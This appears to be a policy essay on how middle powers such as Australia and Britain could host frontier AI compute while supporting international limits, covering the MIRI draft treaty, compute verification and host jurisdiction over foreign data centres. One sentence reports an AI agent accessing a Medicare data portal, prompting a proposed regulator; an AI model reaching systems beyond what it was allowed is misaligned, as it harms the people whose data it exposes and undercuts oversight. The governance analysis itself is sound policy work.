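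A host that joined this coalition before the United States did would find it very hard to combine membership with a compute-for-access deal. Australia, for example, would have to restrict imports of American AI services while hosting Anthropic's campus near Brisbane, and the work there might itself cross a red line.

### The MIRI draft and what it would ask of a host

The MIRI draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead begins with the superpowers. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

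The limits would depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Below 10²² operations, anyone could train without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. Training China's DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model in early 2025, took about four times that maximum. The largest cluster on Epoch AI's list could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than half an hour.

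Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two to five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on how efficiently they ran. Governments would have to find existing chips, consolidate them and track new ones from the factory.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a cap on computing power. The number of operations developers need to reach a given level of AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Without limits on research, the cap would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

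A host country would have to do several things under these rules:

- It would have to ban large training runs and the restricted research in its own law.
- It would have to locate every sizeable cluster in the country, including those at universities and banks, and move the chips into monitored sites.
- It would have to give inspectors continuing physical access to data centres, including those that foreign companies run.

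The draft gives special support to independent checks by Washington and Beijing. The Australian government might therefore have to let Chinese inspectors, or inspectors Beijing trusted, into an American company's campus in Queensland.

Existing models could stay in use, so a campus that served them would keep much of its value. A campus for training frontier models would lose its purpose, along with the bargaining power that Egan, the CNAS researcher, hopes Australia could gain from it. The limits would also hurt national AI projects. South Korea's A.X K1 is small by American standards, but judging by its chip count and training time, it appears to have used two to four times the training compute that would be legal.

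Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not sign this now. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more burdensome limits as political support grows. Delay is risky, though, because the draft leaves inference fairly free on the assumption that today's models are safe enough to run, and they concede that this would change once a model could do much of AI research on its own. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. If they are, a host cannot assume that an inference site would escape the limits.

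### A promise to respect other states

Another way to protect middle powers is to let the leading country build superintelligence but have it make binding commitments first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race. Both have reason to agree while neither knows who will win, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make such a deal.

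Middle powers cannot offer the same trade, since they have almost no chance of winning. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that they should use other leverage, above all America's need for their help against China. He says they should first seek access to frontier AI and keep as much economic and military power as they can. He also says they should demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

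Other governments would find it extremely difficult to confirm that the United States had kept such a promise. They would need to know that the developer had trained the model to refuse, that the training had worked, and that the American military was using only that model. They would also need to know that no future president could retrain the model, replace it or send soldiers to switch it off, a problem Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. A host with access to a data centre might establish which model was running there, but the most important systems would probably run on American soil.

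A promise that Washington could not break would require it to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently, which is close to the disaster that people worried about loss of control want to prevent. Davidson suggests a less drastic commitment of two years at a time, but this would protect middle powers only while it lasted. His more practical idea is to ask now for the written rules that govern how AI systems behave in the American government, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. If the rules were published, allies could at least object to them before a system became powerful, though the rules would not prove how the system behaves.

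### Where diplomacy stands

The best-known call for limits in 2026 came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It does not call for a pause. The 1,171 names on one version include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked with the White House about building such tools.

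Middle powers have no particular role in the statement, although any international effort would need partners. Christian Ryan, a signatory at Anthropic, wrote that as a foreign national he saw American support as "existential" for the free world's liberties. His remark suggests that even foreign supporters of limits expect to depend heavily on Washington.

Washington's response was mostly domestic. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for four layers of checks and audits of the companies, some by outside evaluators and independent boards. The text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it a start. No other government signed it, even though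 some of these companies train or run models abroad. A host country that wanted the same audits at its sites would have to write them into its own contracts or laws.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

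Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump again rejected global regulation the same day (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

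These talks weaken the argument that the superpowers will never discuss limits. But a rule about military decisions does not restrict training, and other countries cannot check whether it is followed. Middle powers did not take part in either summit, so for now they can influence the result only through their own relations with Washington and Beijing.

### Whether a middle power's call for a pause would matter

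The main objection to the limits-first view is that nobody would listen to a middle power that called for limits. Australia trains no frontier models, so it has nothing to pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Leicht's warning about national rules also applies: a country that annoys developers may lose their investment without changing frontier development.

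The objection is largely right about a single country acting alone, but the coalition replies that its members would act together. Because the agreement takes effect only when its signatories reach 20 per cent of GDP and population, a country could sign early without imposing penalties on a superpower, and its signature would show others that support was growing. The fifth or tenth government to sign takes a much smaller risk than one that announces sanctions by itself.

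Whether the coalition could then change the superpowers' behaviour depends on why they are racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and compares the risk of catastrophe with the gap between them and the size of the winner's prize. In one of its scenarios, both would prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other would cheat. Outside countries could help by making cheating easier to detect and less worthwhile. When the rivals are nearly level, however, racing can be the only stable outcome, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. Persuasion would achieve little in that case, and the coalition would need penalties severe enough to make winning unattractive.

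The coalition's members do have some leverage. MIRI argues that a coalition can stop superintelligence even if some countries don't join, provided it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Taiwan and the Netherlands are crucial to the first two, but American companies dominate the cloud. The superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within several years. In the meantime, Washington could put pressure on members one at a time, through trade or the security guarantees that many of them depend on. Even according to the coalition plan, complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach.

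So the reply succeeds only if a large coalition forms early, and there is no sign of one yet. The case that middle powers matter is stronger once the superpowers have agreed. Scher and colleagues expect that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, perhaps a couple of years. A country that hosts gigawatts of chips is an obvious place for a developer to catch up, so the superpowers would need its cooperation.

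### Loss of sovereignty or use of it

Supporters of international limits argue that a state would be using its sovereignty if it accepted Chinese inspectors in Queensland and a legal ban on national models by treaty, even though this sounds like a surrender. They point out that states already accept limits this way in arms control, and argue that a state keeps its authority if it can leave. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the MIRI draft has procedures for amendment, disputes and orderly withdrawal.

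That answer is convincing only if a country can realistically refuse. Under the draft, countries outside the agreement could not own or operate the relevant AI chips, and they could face sanctions or, eventually, action to disrupt their projects. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes the arrangement as a defensive military alliance. A middle power would formally be free to stay out or withdraw, but doing so would mean losing its AI industry.

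How much a country gives up also depends on what it hoped to do. A host with no frontier developer gives up little when it bans training runs that it could not afford anyway, and it gains protection from the same runs elsewhere. South Korea, however, would give up a working national programme. Stauffacher's claim that cooperation on extreme risks can leave most policy to each state does not fit this draft well, because a cap of 10²⁴ operations covers many models that nobody considers dangerous today.

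The more serious problem is who makes the decisions. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Scher and colleagues defend this because a small group can change the rules quickly, but every other country would live under limits that two foreign governments could tighten or relax. The coalition plan is better in this respect because middle powers would write the red lines themselves.

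The draft allows the council to admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A country that hosts a large share of the world's training chips could argue that it qualifies, and its chance of winning a seat would be highest before it signed.

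## The case that verification serves both goals

A government needs verification both to know whether a developer is delivering the access it guaranteed and to know whether anybody is exceeding a cap on training. Some analysts conclude that a middle power should build its own means of checking. The staff and equipment Australia uses to check what a foreign company is running in Queensland could later help to police a treaty.

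### The argument step by step

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A host cannot govern foreign AI systems that it cannot observe.
2. Verification capacity lets the host observe them.
3. A treaty on advanced AI would need the same methods, and those methods are immature.
4. A host that uses the methods at home produces evidence of which ones work.
5. So one investment in verification serves both sovereignty and safety.

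No single author seems to have published all five steps together. Tom Milton comes close to the conclusion in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), where he writes that tools for slowing AI development could also help with "the control and safe diffusion of advanced AI systems". The nearest Australian version, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, followed in September and argues mainly from the needs of a treaty. Support for the individual steps often comes from writing on other subjects.

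Most of the argument is empirical. It depends on whether the available methods show a host what it needs to see, whether a treaty would use the same methods, and whether using them at home teaches anyone much. The only well-established factual claim is that the methods are immature. Whether governing requires observing depends partly on what counts as governing, since a government can pass a law, or sue after an accident, without looking inside a data centre. It also depends on how well companies obey rules that nobody checks, which is a factual question. The conclusion also assumes that one shared programme achieves more than the same money spent on two separate ones, and nobody has costed that.

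### What a host gains by observing

Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to keep enough expertise at home to "integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems", so that they still have options if the relationship deteriorates. A commentary on Britain from Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) argues that "the locus of control, not the source of technology" matters strategically. On that view, a country could run American models on American chips and still be sovereign, provided it had real control over how they operated.

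This argument is convincing for the site itself. If a permit allows only inference but the regulator cannot tell inference from training, the regulator has to take the company's word that it is complying.

The case is less convincing for AI in general, because most of the foreign AI that affects a country runs somewhere else. In November 2026 the Australian government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Records from Australian data centres would help investigate such an incident only if the agent had been running in one of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on where the hardware is.

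A government with good methods also needs the right to use them. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most respected in the field, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute to standards and best practice across the industry. Even with full cooperation, testing a model that a company hands over is a different job from monitoring a data centre, and a host would need staff who could do both.

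Some people who put sovereignty first would not spend the money this way. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends that Australia host training for American developers but keep its AI Safety Institute narrowly focused on national security evaluations, informed by intelligence about adversaries. A broader mandate, it argues, would duplicate work that the United States can get elsewhere. That is a sensible objection if the institute's purpose is to be useful to Washington, but a weak one if its purpose is to check what American companies do in Australia, because Washington has little reason to do that on Australia's behalf.

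### How far the methods overlap

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the clearest support for the claim that treaty verifiers and national regulators would use the same methods. They work through three tasks that a host's regulator might also want to do: finding out where AI chips are, confirming that no large training run is under way at a known site, and confirming that an evaluation tested the real model. They had a US-China agreement in mind, but they say many of the mechanisms also suit domestic regulation, so early work could be useful even if no treaty follows. They also say the vast majority of the approaches need years of research before anyone can use them.

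They do not claim the overlap is complete. Their analysis assumes a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the checks, whereas a national regulator usually faces a company. They list domestic regulation, with its less capable adversaries, as a subject that needs separate study. A method that catches a careless company might fail against an intelligence service, and a method strong enough for rival states might be needlessly expensive for a regulator that can send an inspector.

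The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that much of the hardware work needed for verification is also needed to protect frontier models from physical attack and hacking. A developer worried about theft might therefore welcome some of the equipment that a regulator wants to install.

### Whether use at home produces useful evidence

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that research and government policy now can make later agreements easier to verify. It predicts that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme it describes combines special-purpose hardware inside data centres with a separate, jointly verified data centre where the parties can run computations without revealing each other's secrets. A host could offer a working site where engineers test the hardware.

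The same work gives a less favourable assessment of detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, predicting severe political obstacles. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions seems closer to that category, and experience gained in a Queensland data centre would help little in verifying it.

A host might help most by supplying a rule to test tools against. Egan told Walker that the field still lacks both the rules its tools should enforce and the tools that would show which rules are practical. Engineers have the same complaint. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from Amodo, the company Milton runs, asks governments and developers to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines how to turn broad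 goals into "concrete, checkable claims". A permit that says "inference only" contains such a claim, and engineers can start working on how to check it without waiting for a treaty.

The host may practise the wrong verification methods. Because it has legal authority over the building, its cheapest way to check a permit is to send in inspectors, read the logs and interview the staff. Rival states will want methods that reveal far less. A government that did only what its own law required could run an excellent inspection service and learn almost nothing about the hard part of a treaty, which is checking compliance without revealing too much. To learn that, it would have to pay extra to test stricter methods than it needs for itself. Some experience from ordinary inspections would still carry over, since Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for technology that is not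 ready, in treaties as well as at home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts a gradual transition from national rules to an international agency, with trial audits and inspections of data centres as the fifth phase.

Good evidence alone would not settle a negotiation. Even if trials showed that a method catches nineteen out of twenty disguised training runs, each government would still have to decide whether that was enough. War on the Rocks describes this kind of decision as a political judgment in a retrospective on the nuclear test-ban talks.

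### Milton's proposal for Britain

Milton's company, Amodo, is a research and development firm in Sheffield, and he acknowledges that he is "talking our own book" in recommending verification. He argues from the success of the AI Security Institute, which Britain set up early and which, by his account, became the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. He wants the government to make a similar bet on verification while few others are working on it, and thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

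The plan centres on a verification team inside the institute. The team would do its own research, coordinate and fund British groups, and represent Britain in international discussions. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on digital security, would contribute its expertise. Before the team exists, the institute could review pilots that others are building, including Amodo's, and try to defeat them by disguising training as inference. It could also ask developers which projects they most want finished.

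Milton suggests testing verification methods in the AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres, and at national facilities such as the Isambard supercomputer. Experiments there would show whether a site could prove it was following a rule without exposing confidential data, as Britain once tried to do with mock weapons inspections. He wants early grants for companies, charities and universities, possibly co-funded by philanthropic funders or by ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. In joint experiments, developers and other governments would attack the methods. He also wants Britain to raise verification at the United Nations, start multilateral talks, and make it a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

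Several of these steps would help Milton's own business, and his claim that Britain could gain important international leverage "within just a few weeks" reads like a sales pitch. The proposal for outside attacks on existing pilots is better, because it would expose Amodo's equipment to expert scrutiny and the results would be useful whoever sold the product.

His case for leverage is weaker. He lists verification alongside the Netherlands' ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, whose power comes from making things that nobody else can. A verification tool is useful to a treaty only if rival governments can inspect it and check that it has no hidden weakness, but the more open the design is, the more easily another country can build it. Britain could still gain influence from having the people who understand the tools best, as it has with model testing, though this is a softer kind of power than a monopoly.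 This influence is also a different benefit from the one in the five-step argument, in which sovereignty comes from seeing what foreign systems do inside the country.

British policy since August has been more modest. The AI Security Institute announced its work on best practice in October. Later that month, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) set out five headings for data centres: electricity bills, local communities, environmental standards, jobs and Britain's security. A duty to support verification would fit best under security.

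### An Australian version

The Lowy Institute article proposes that Canberra fund a dedicated research programme, open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. Two existing bodies, which are not currently connected, would plan it together. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office regulates the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and already researches verification techniques. The AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million over four years, has links to the frontier developers but is not explicitly tasked with verification.

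Australia already has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development. The article proposes voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring equipment and let researchers in. New sites are especially useful because engineers can include the equipment in the design. One candidate method is monitoring electricity use, which early results suggest can help distinguish training from other work.

It also argues that having no frontier developer is an advantage, because a country with its own laboratories might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their competitors. Australia has no such companies to favour, but this advantage shrinks as the country comes to depend on American ones. A government that had built its AI policy around a campus near Brisbane would have a reason to go easy on the tenant.

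Voluntary pilots suit a research programme, because an operator has no reason to conceal anything in a test it has agreed to. They do less for sovereignty, because an operator can refuse to take part or leave when the results become awkward, and the sites that most need checking may be the ones that decline.

### One record with two users

An example shows how much the two purposes share. Suppose a foreign company runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site in Queensland under a permit that allows only inference. Each month the hardware produces a signed record of which chips ran, for how long, and how many chip-hours went to training and to inference. The record also includes a fingerprint of every model, which is a short code calculated from the weights that changes if they change.

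The signature lets a reader confirm which hardware issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not guarantee that the contents are true, because the hardware will sign a false statement if the company can disguise training as inference.

The record goes first to the Australian regulator. An official checks the training figure against the permit, and the fingerprint against that of the version the AI Safety Institute tested. If the law allowed training after notice, the official could also check that notice was given. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify the host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power confirms the notice before granting access.

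The official also checks whether a model that the developer promised to Australians is still running. In June 2026, a record like this would have shown Fable 5 stopping. It would not have kept the model available, but it could have provided proof for a financial penalty of the kind Egan suggests. If any figures look wrong, the official can question the operator, send an inspector or threaten the permit. Because the regulator has these powers, it can tolerate small gaps in the record.

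The regulator then passes the record to a negotiator from a rival state, who wants to know whether anyone has broken a cap on training. Small gaps in the record now matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size takes roughly 280,000 to 700,000 H100-hours. The Queensland site has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so one per cent of them would be enough for a run at the limit. At a site as large as Colossus 2 in Memphis, less than a tenth of one per cent would be enough. According to Scher and Thiergart, the aim is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, which they say is difficult with most ways of classifying the work.

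Even a perfect record covers only one site, so the negotiator also has to worry about undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for these using information from data-centre suppliers, satellite and infrared images, and inspections of suspect sites. It also suggests comparing declared data centres with their building plans to check for hidden rooms. Scher and colleagues expect checks on other countries' large data centres to be straightforward, because intelligence agencies probably know about them already. Checks on smaller ones would depend more on each country's own efforts under international oversight. A host's regulator could help search its own country but has no authority elsewhere.

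The developer will object to sharing the record at all. It might let Australian officials see its chip count and mix of work under national secrecy laws, but still refuse to let Beijing see them. The UN board warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity can reveal sensitive information. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, and withhold the model weights, the training and customer data, and unrelated details of the site. Australia could share only the total chip-hours and the split between training and inference, but the negotiator would then have to trust Australia about whatever it had left out.

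That trust is hard to give because the Australian government might have helped an ally's company to hide a training run. Under a treaty, other countries check the same government that checks the company at home, so the methods have to work even if the state that controls the site is cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, tries to design for this case, with equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing private information.

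| Need | Host's regulator | Treaty negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Training or inference | Needed to enforce the permit | Needed to enforce the cap |
| Legal compliance | National law and the terms of the permit | Only the limits in the treaty |
| Model identity | Confirms that the institute tested this version | Needed only if the treaty covers particular models |
| Continuity of service | Shows whether a promised model is running | Not needed |
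| Undeclared training | A concern within the country | A concern in every country |
| Confidentiality | National law can protect what officials see | A rival must learn nothing beyond the agreed claims |
| Resistance to cheating | Must withstand a company | Must withstand a state |

Both goals require the ability to report accurately how many chips ran and what kind of work they did. This ability is one of the hardest parts of verification to develop, so the conclusion that one investment serves both goals is partly right. But a government that paid only for this ability could not check its access deal or produce a record that a rival would believe. It would have to spend more on each.

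### Egan's separation of verification from hosting

Egan supports verification research and wants Australia to host frontier compute, but she does not use one to justify the other. Walker suggested that a treaty might be a reason to have plenty of compute in some liberal democracy, and asked what Australia would add over Japan, Canada or Britain. She replied that verification was separate from the case for building compute in Australia, and that she would like the country's AI Safety Institute to work on it "regardless of Australia's approach to compute" because the results are a public good. When Walker doubted that an American ally could be a neutral host, she said the aim was technology that made it unnecessary to trust the host.

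She hopes for a common design that many countries outside the United States and China have helped to develop and can test for themselves. Under that plan, it matters little which country invented a method or whose data centre was used for the first trial. China and the United States already host compute, and a treaty would have to cover their sites whatever Australia did.

Milton's proposal fits her view better than it fits the five-step argument. He recommends verification to Britain partly as a substitute for hosting, because Britain has not managed to build large data centres. The early experiments do not need a gigawatt site either. Amodo is building its pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing is testing methods on racks inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both failures and successes.

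Hosting becomes more useful once a verification method has worked on a few racks and engineers need to test it across a hundred thousand chips serving paying customers. A host government can ask for access to run that test, and it can use the results immediately in its own permits. This gives a country that already hosts frontier compute good reason to invest in verification, but it is a weak reason to seek a data centre, since a non-host could arrange trials with a willing operator abroad.

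Australia's institute could start research on a small cluster now, before the Brisbane campus opens. Access for later trials is a separate request, which the government would do better to make before the designs are final, when adding the equipment is cheapest.

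## How much control a host has over a foreign company's data centre

A government that asks to test equipment at an American company's site assumes it has authority there. The United States Studies Centre complains that Australia "conflates the presence of data centres on its soil with sovereignty". Location does give a host real powers, but most of them are powers to stop things, and the company's home government also has powers over the site.

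### Two governments with a claim

Under the territorial principle in international law, a state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Australia can therefore tax a data centre near Brisbane, set safety rules for it and prosecute its managers, whoever owns the chips.

The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026) that the United States and China both legally require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. The American law is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers an Amazon server in Sydney as well as one in Virginia.

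Both claims can be valid at once, so control depends in practice on who can enforce an order. A state normally cannot send its officers into another country without permission. American agents therefore cannot enter a data centre in Queensland, but they can serve an order on the company's head office, whose engineers can shut down the Queensland systems over a network. Australian police can enter the building, but they have no direct power over the engineers in California who hold the passwords. If the two governments gave contradictory orders, the company would probably obey the government that could hurt it more. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the US government even though it disagreed.

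The US government also has some control over the equipment. US export controls still apply to advanced chips after they leave the United States, so an owner may need a US licence to resell them or move them to another country. Export rules probably cover model weights too, so a developer might need US permission to put its best model in a data centre in the host country.

A home government can also use taxes to influence a site abroad. In November 2026 President Trump pledged to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) describes the pledge as a risk to projects in Australia. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister, replied that these data centres also benefit the United States, according to Cedar News' *Australian data centres a 'national security interest', Marles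 says* (2026). The US government would not need Australia's cooperation to collect such a tax.

### Who operates the data centres

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the operator of a data centre answers to a foreign government. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. After checking every entry by hand, they had a list of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

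American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these tended to be the large ones. Weighted by reported investment, a rough substitute for computing power, their share was 48 per cent, and 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of the total investment, and companies from the host country for only 11 per cent.

About 36 per cent of the investment has no identified operator, partly because planned sites often have not announced one. Even if all the unidentified operators were domestic, the domestic share would reach only 47 per cent, slightly below the American share. If they instead had the same mix of nationalities as the known operators, the American share would be about 75 per cent.

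The figures have other weaknesses. The costs of many projects were never disclosed, Chinese projects are probably undercounted, and the same money buys more computing power in some countries than in others. The search question also included the phrase "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects with foreign operators. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects and the plans for gigawatt campuses in Australia. Richardson and colleagues call their result an initial estimate.

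They then calculate how far American jurisdiction might extend. About 54 per cent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, according to an industry estimate they cite. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent gives about 76 per cent. Washington could make a legal claim over this share, but its ability to enforce that claim abroad would depend on the company's cooperation and on agreements with the host.

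Using a local operator does not remove a host's dependence on foreign suppliers. More than three-fifths of the sovereign AI projects that CNAS tracks have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies may become more dependent on American chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April 2026, though some of these may have undisclosed foreign partners.

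### What "sovereign" products change

American companies market products as "sovereign" in response to demand for independence from American providers. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey, covers those sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The cloud products differ mainly in how far they separate the customer from the American provider.

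In the mildest version, the provider still owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls, such as storing all the data in the customer's country or letting the customer keep the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an implicit admission that the companies could receive such an order.

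Other products put a local company in charge. In France, S3NS, which is mostly owned by the French company Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and a French joint venture called Bleu runs one built on Microsoft's. This arrangement is meant to keep the data with a company that American courts cannot easily command. It gives less protection against an export ban, since the technology still comes from Google or Microsoft.

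Defence ministries and intelligence agencies can buy systems with no connection to the provider's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. These systems should keep working if the provider cuts off its other customers, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of the systems are.

All of these products protect a customer from its cloud provider. In a frontier training cluster the developer is the customer, so the encryption that keeps out a cloud company could also keep out the host's inspectors. OpenAI's programme for governments offers local access to its models and some customisation, but it doesn't let partner countries inspect or modify the underlying systems either.

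### What a host can do without the company

A host can cut off the electricity without the company's cooperation, and the chips stop once any backup power runs out. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a developer might lose only the work done since the last copy and resume elsewhere if it had spare chips. Losing the site for months would harm it far more.

Officials with the right legal powers can also enter the building, count the machines, question staff and copy any records kept there. In an extreme case the government could seize the chips, though it would probably owe compensation and would frighten off other investors.

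To offer a working AI service, a host that seized the chips would also need the model's weights in readable form, the software that serves the model to users and people who know how to operate both. The company could copy the weights to another country and delete the local files before officials arrived. Some chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it, so officials with full physical access might still be unable to tell what the chips were computing.

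The seized cluster would also lose value quickly. Chips fail, newer ones do the same work more cheaply, and the host would have to get replacements from a manufacturer that needed US government approval to sell them. Location checks built into future chips could make it harder to use them elsewhere if they were seized.

These limits matter more for access than for safety. A host government can stop a dangerous training run by switching off the power, if it knows about the run. But switching off the power does not directly help a government that wants its hospitals to keep using a model. The government can only threaten the company with a loss and hope that the company is able to restore the service. During the June cut-off, Anthropic could not have restored the service without defying its own government.

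### Three legal arrangements

The powers described so far assume ordinary local jurisdiction, in which a foreign company must obey the same law as anyone else in the country. The host can add duties through legislation or permits. In November 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended reserving computing capacity for domestic use and setting conditions for companies that train advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. To enforce such conditions, the government has to know who owns and funds a project. Australia's intelligence chief warned that month about data centres whose real owners or funders are unclear, according to Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*.

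A host can also give up some of its jurisdiction to attract investment. In 2025 Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, proposed that the country host "digital embassies", foreign-owned data centres that would be exempt from Australian law. His model was Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. Startup Daily's *Why the Tech Council's ‘digital embassies’ idea surrenders Australian control of AI* argues that the Estonian case is very different. After Russian cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia wanted its government to survive the loss of its computers at home, so it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep encrypted copies of its citizenship, land and business records there under Estonian jurisdiction.

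That treaty builds on the Vienna Convention, which protects state functions and excludes commercial activity. Farquhar's plan would also cover companies, and he accepts that it would require changing the convention. The critic thinks the result would look more like a special economic zone than an embassy.

The objection is strong for frontier compute. An exemption would remove the host's claim over the site but not the home government's claim over the company. Australia would still supply the electricity, and could presumably still cut it off, but it might need the tenant's consent to inspect the building. A narrow exemption for another government's records, such as a backup of a land registry, would carry much less risk because storing them doesn't involve training frontier models.

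In the Gulf, the companies' home government, the United States, sets conditions on chip exports. The United States and the Emirates agreed in May 2025 on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres. The Emirates also promised to fund data centres of equal power in the United States. In November 2025 the department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Both had to meet American security and reporting requirements.

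The Emirates can still pass laws that apply to the campus, but any rule that conflicted with an American licence could endanger the next shipment of chips. The US government has also secured regular information about clusters thousands of kilometres away, while the Australian government would have to negotiate for the same information about a cluster near Brisbane. Operators have reason to meet American conditions because they will need more chips. A host could similarly attach conditions to things a company needs repeatedly, such as expansion permits or additional electricity, instead of granting them all at the start.

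| | Ordinary local jurisdiction | Digital embassy | Gulf project under US licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's law | Applies in full | Gives way where the agreement says so | Applies, alongside US licence conditions |
| Host's right to inspect | Depends on its laws and permits | May need the tenant's consent | Depends on its laws and permits |
| Home government's hold | Over the company, chips and weights | The same | The same, plus regular reports |
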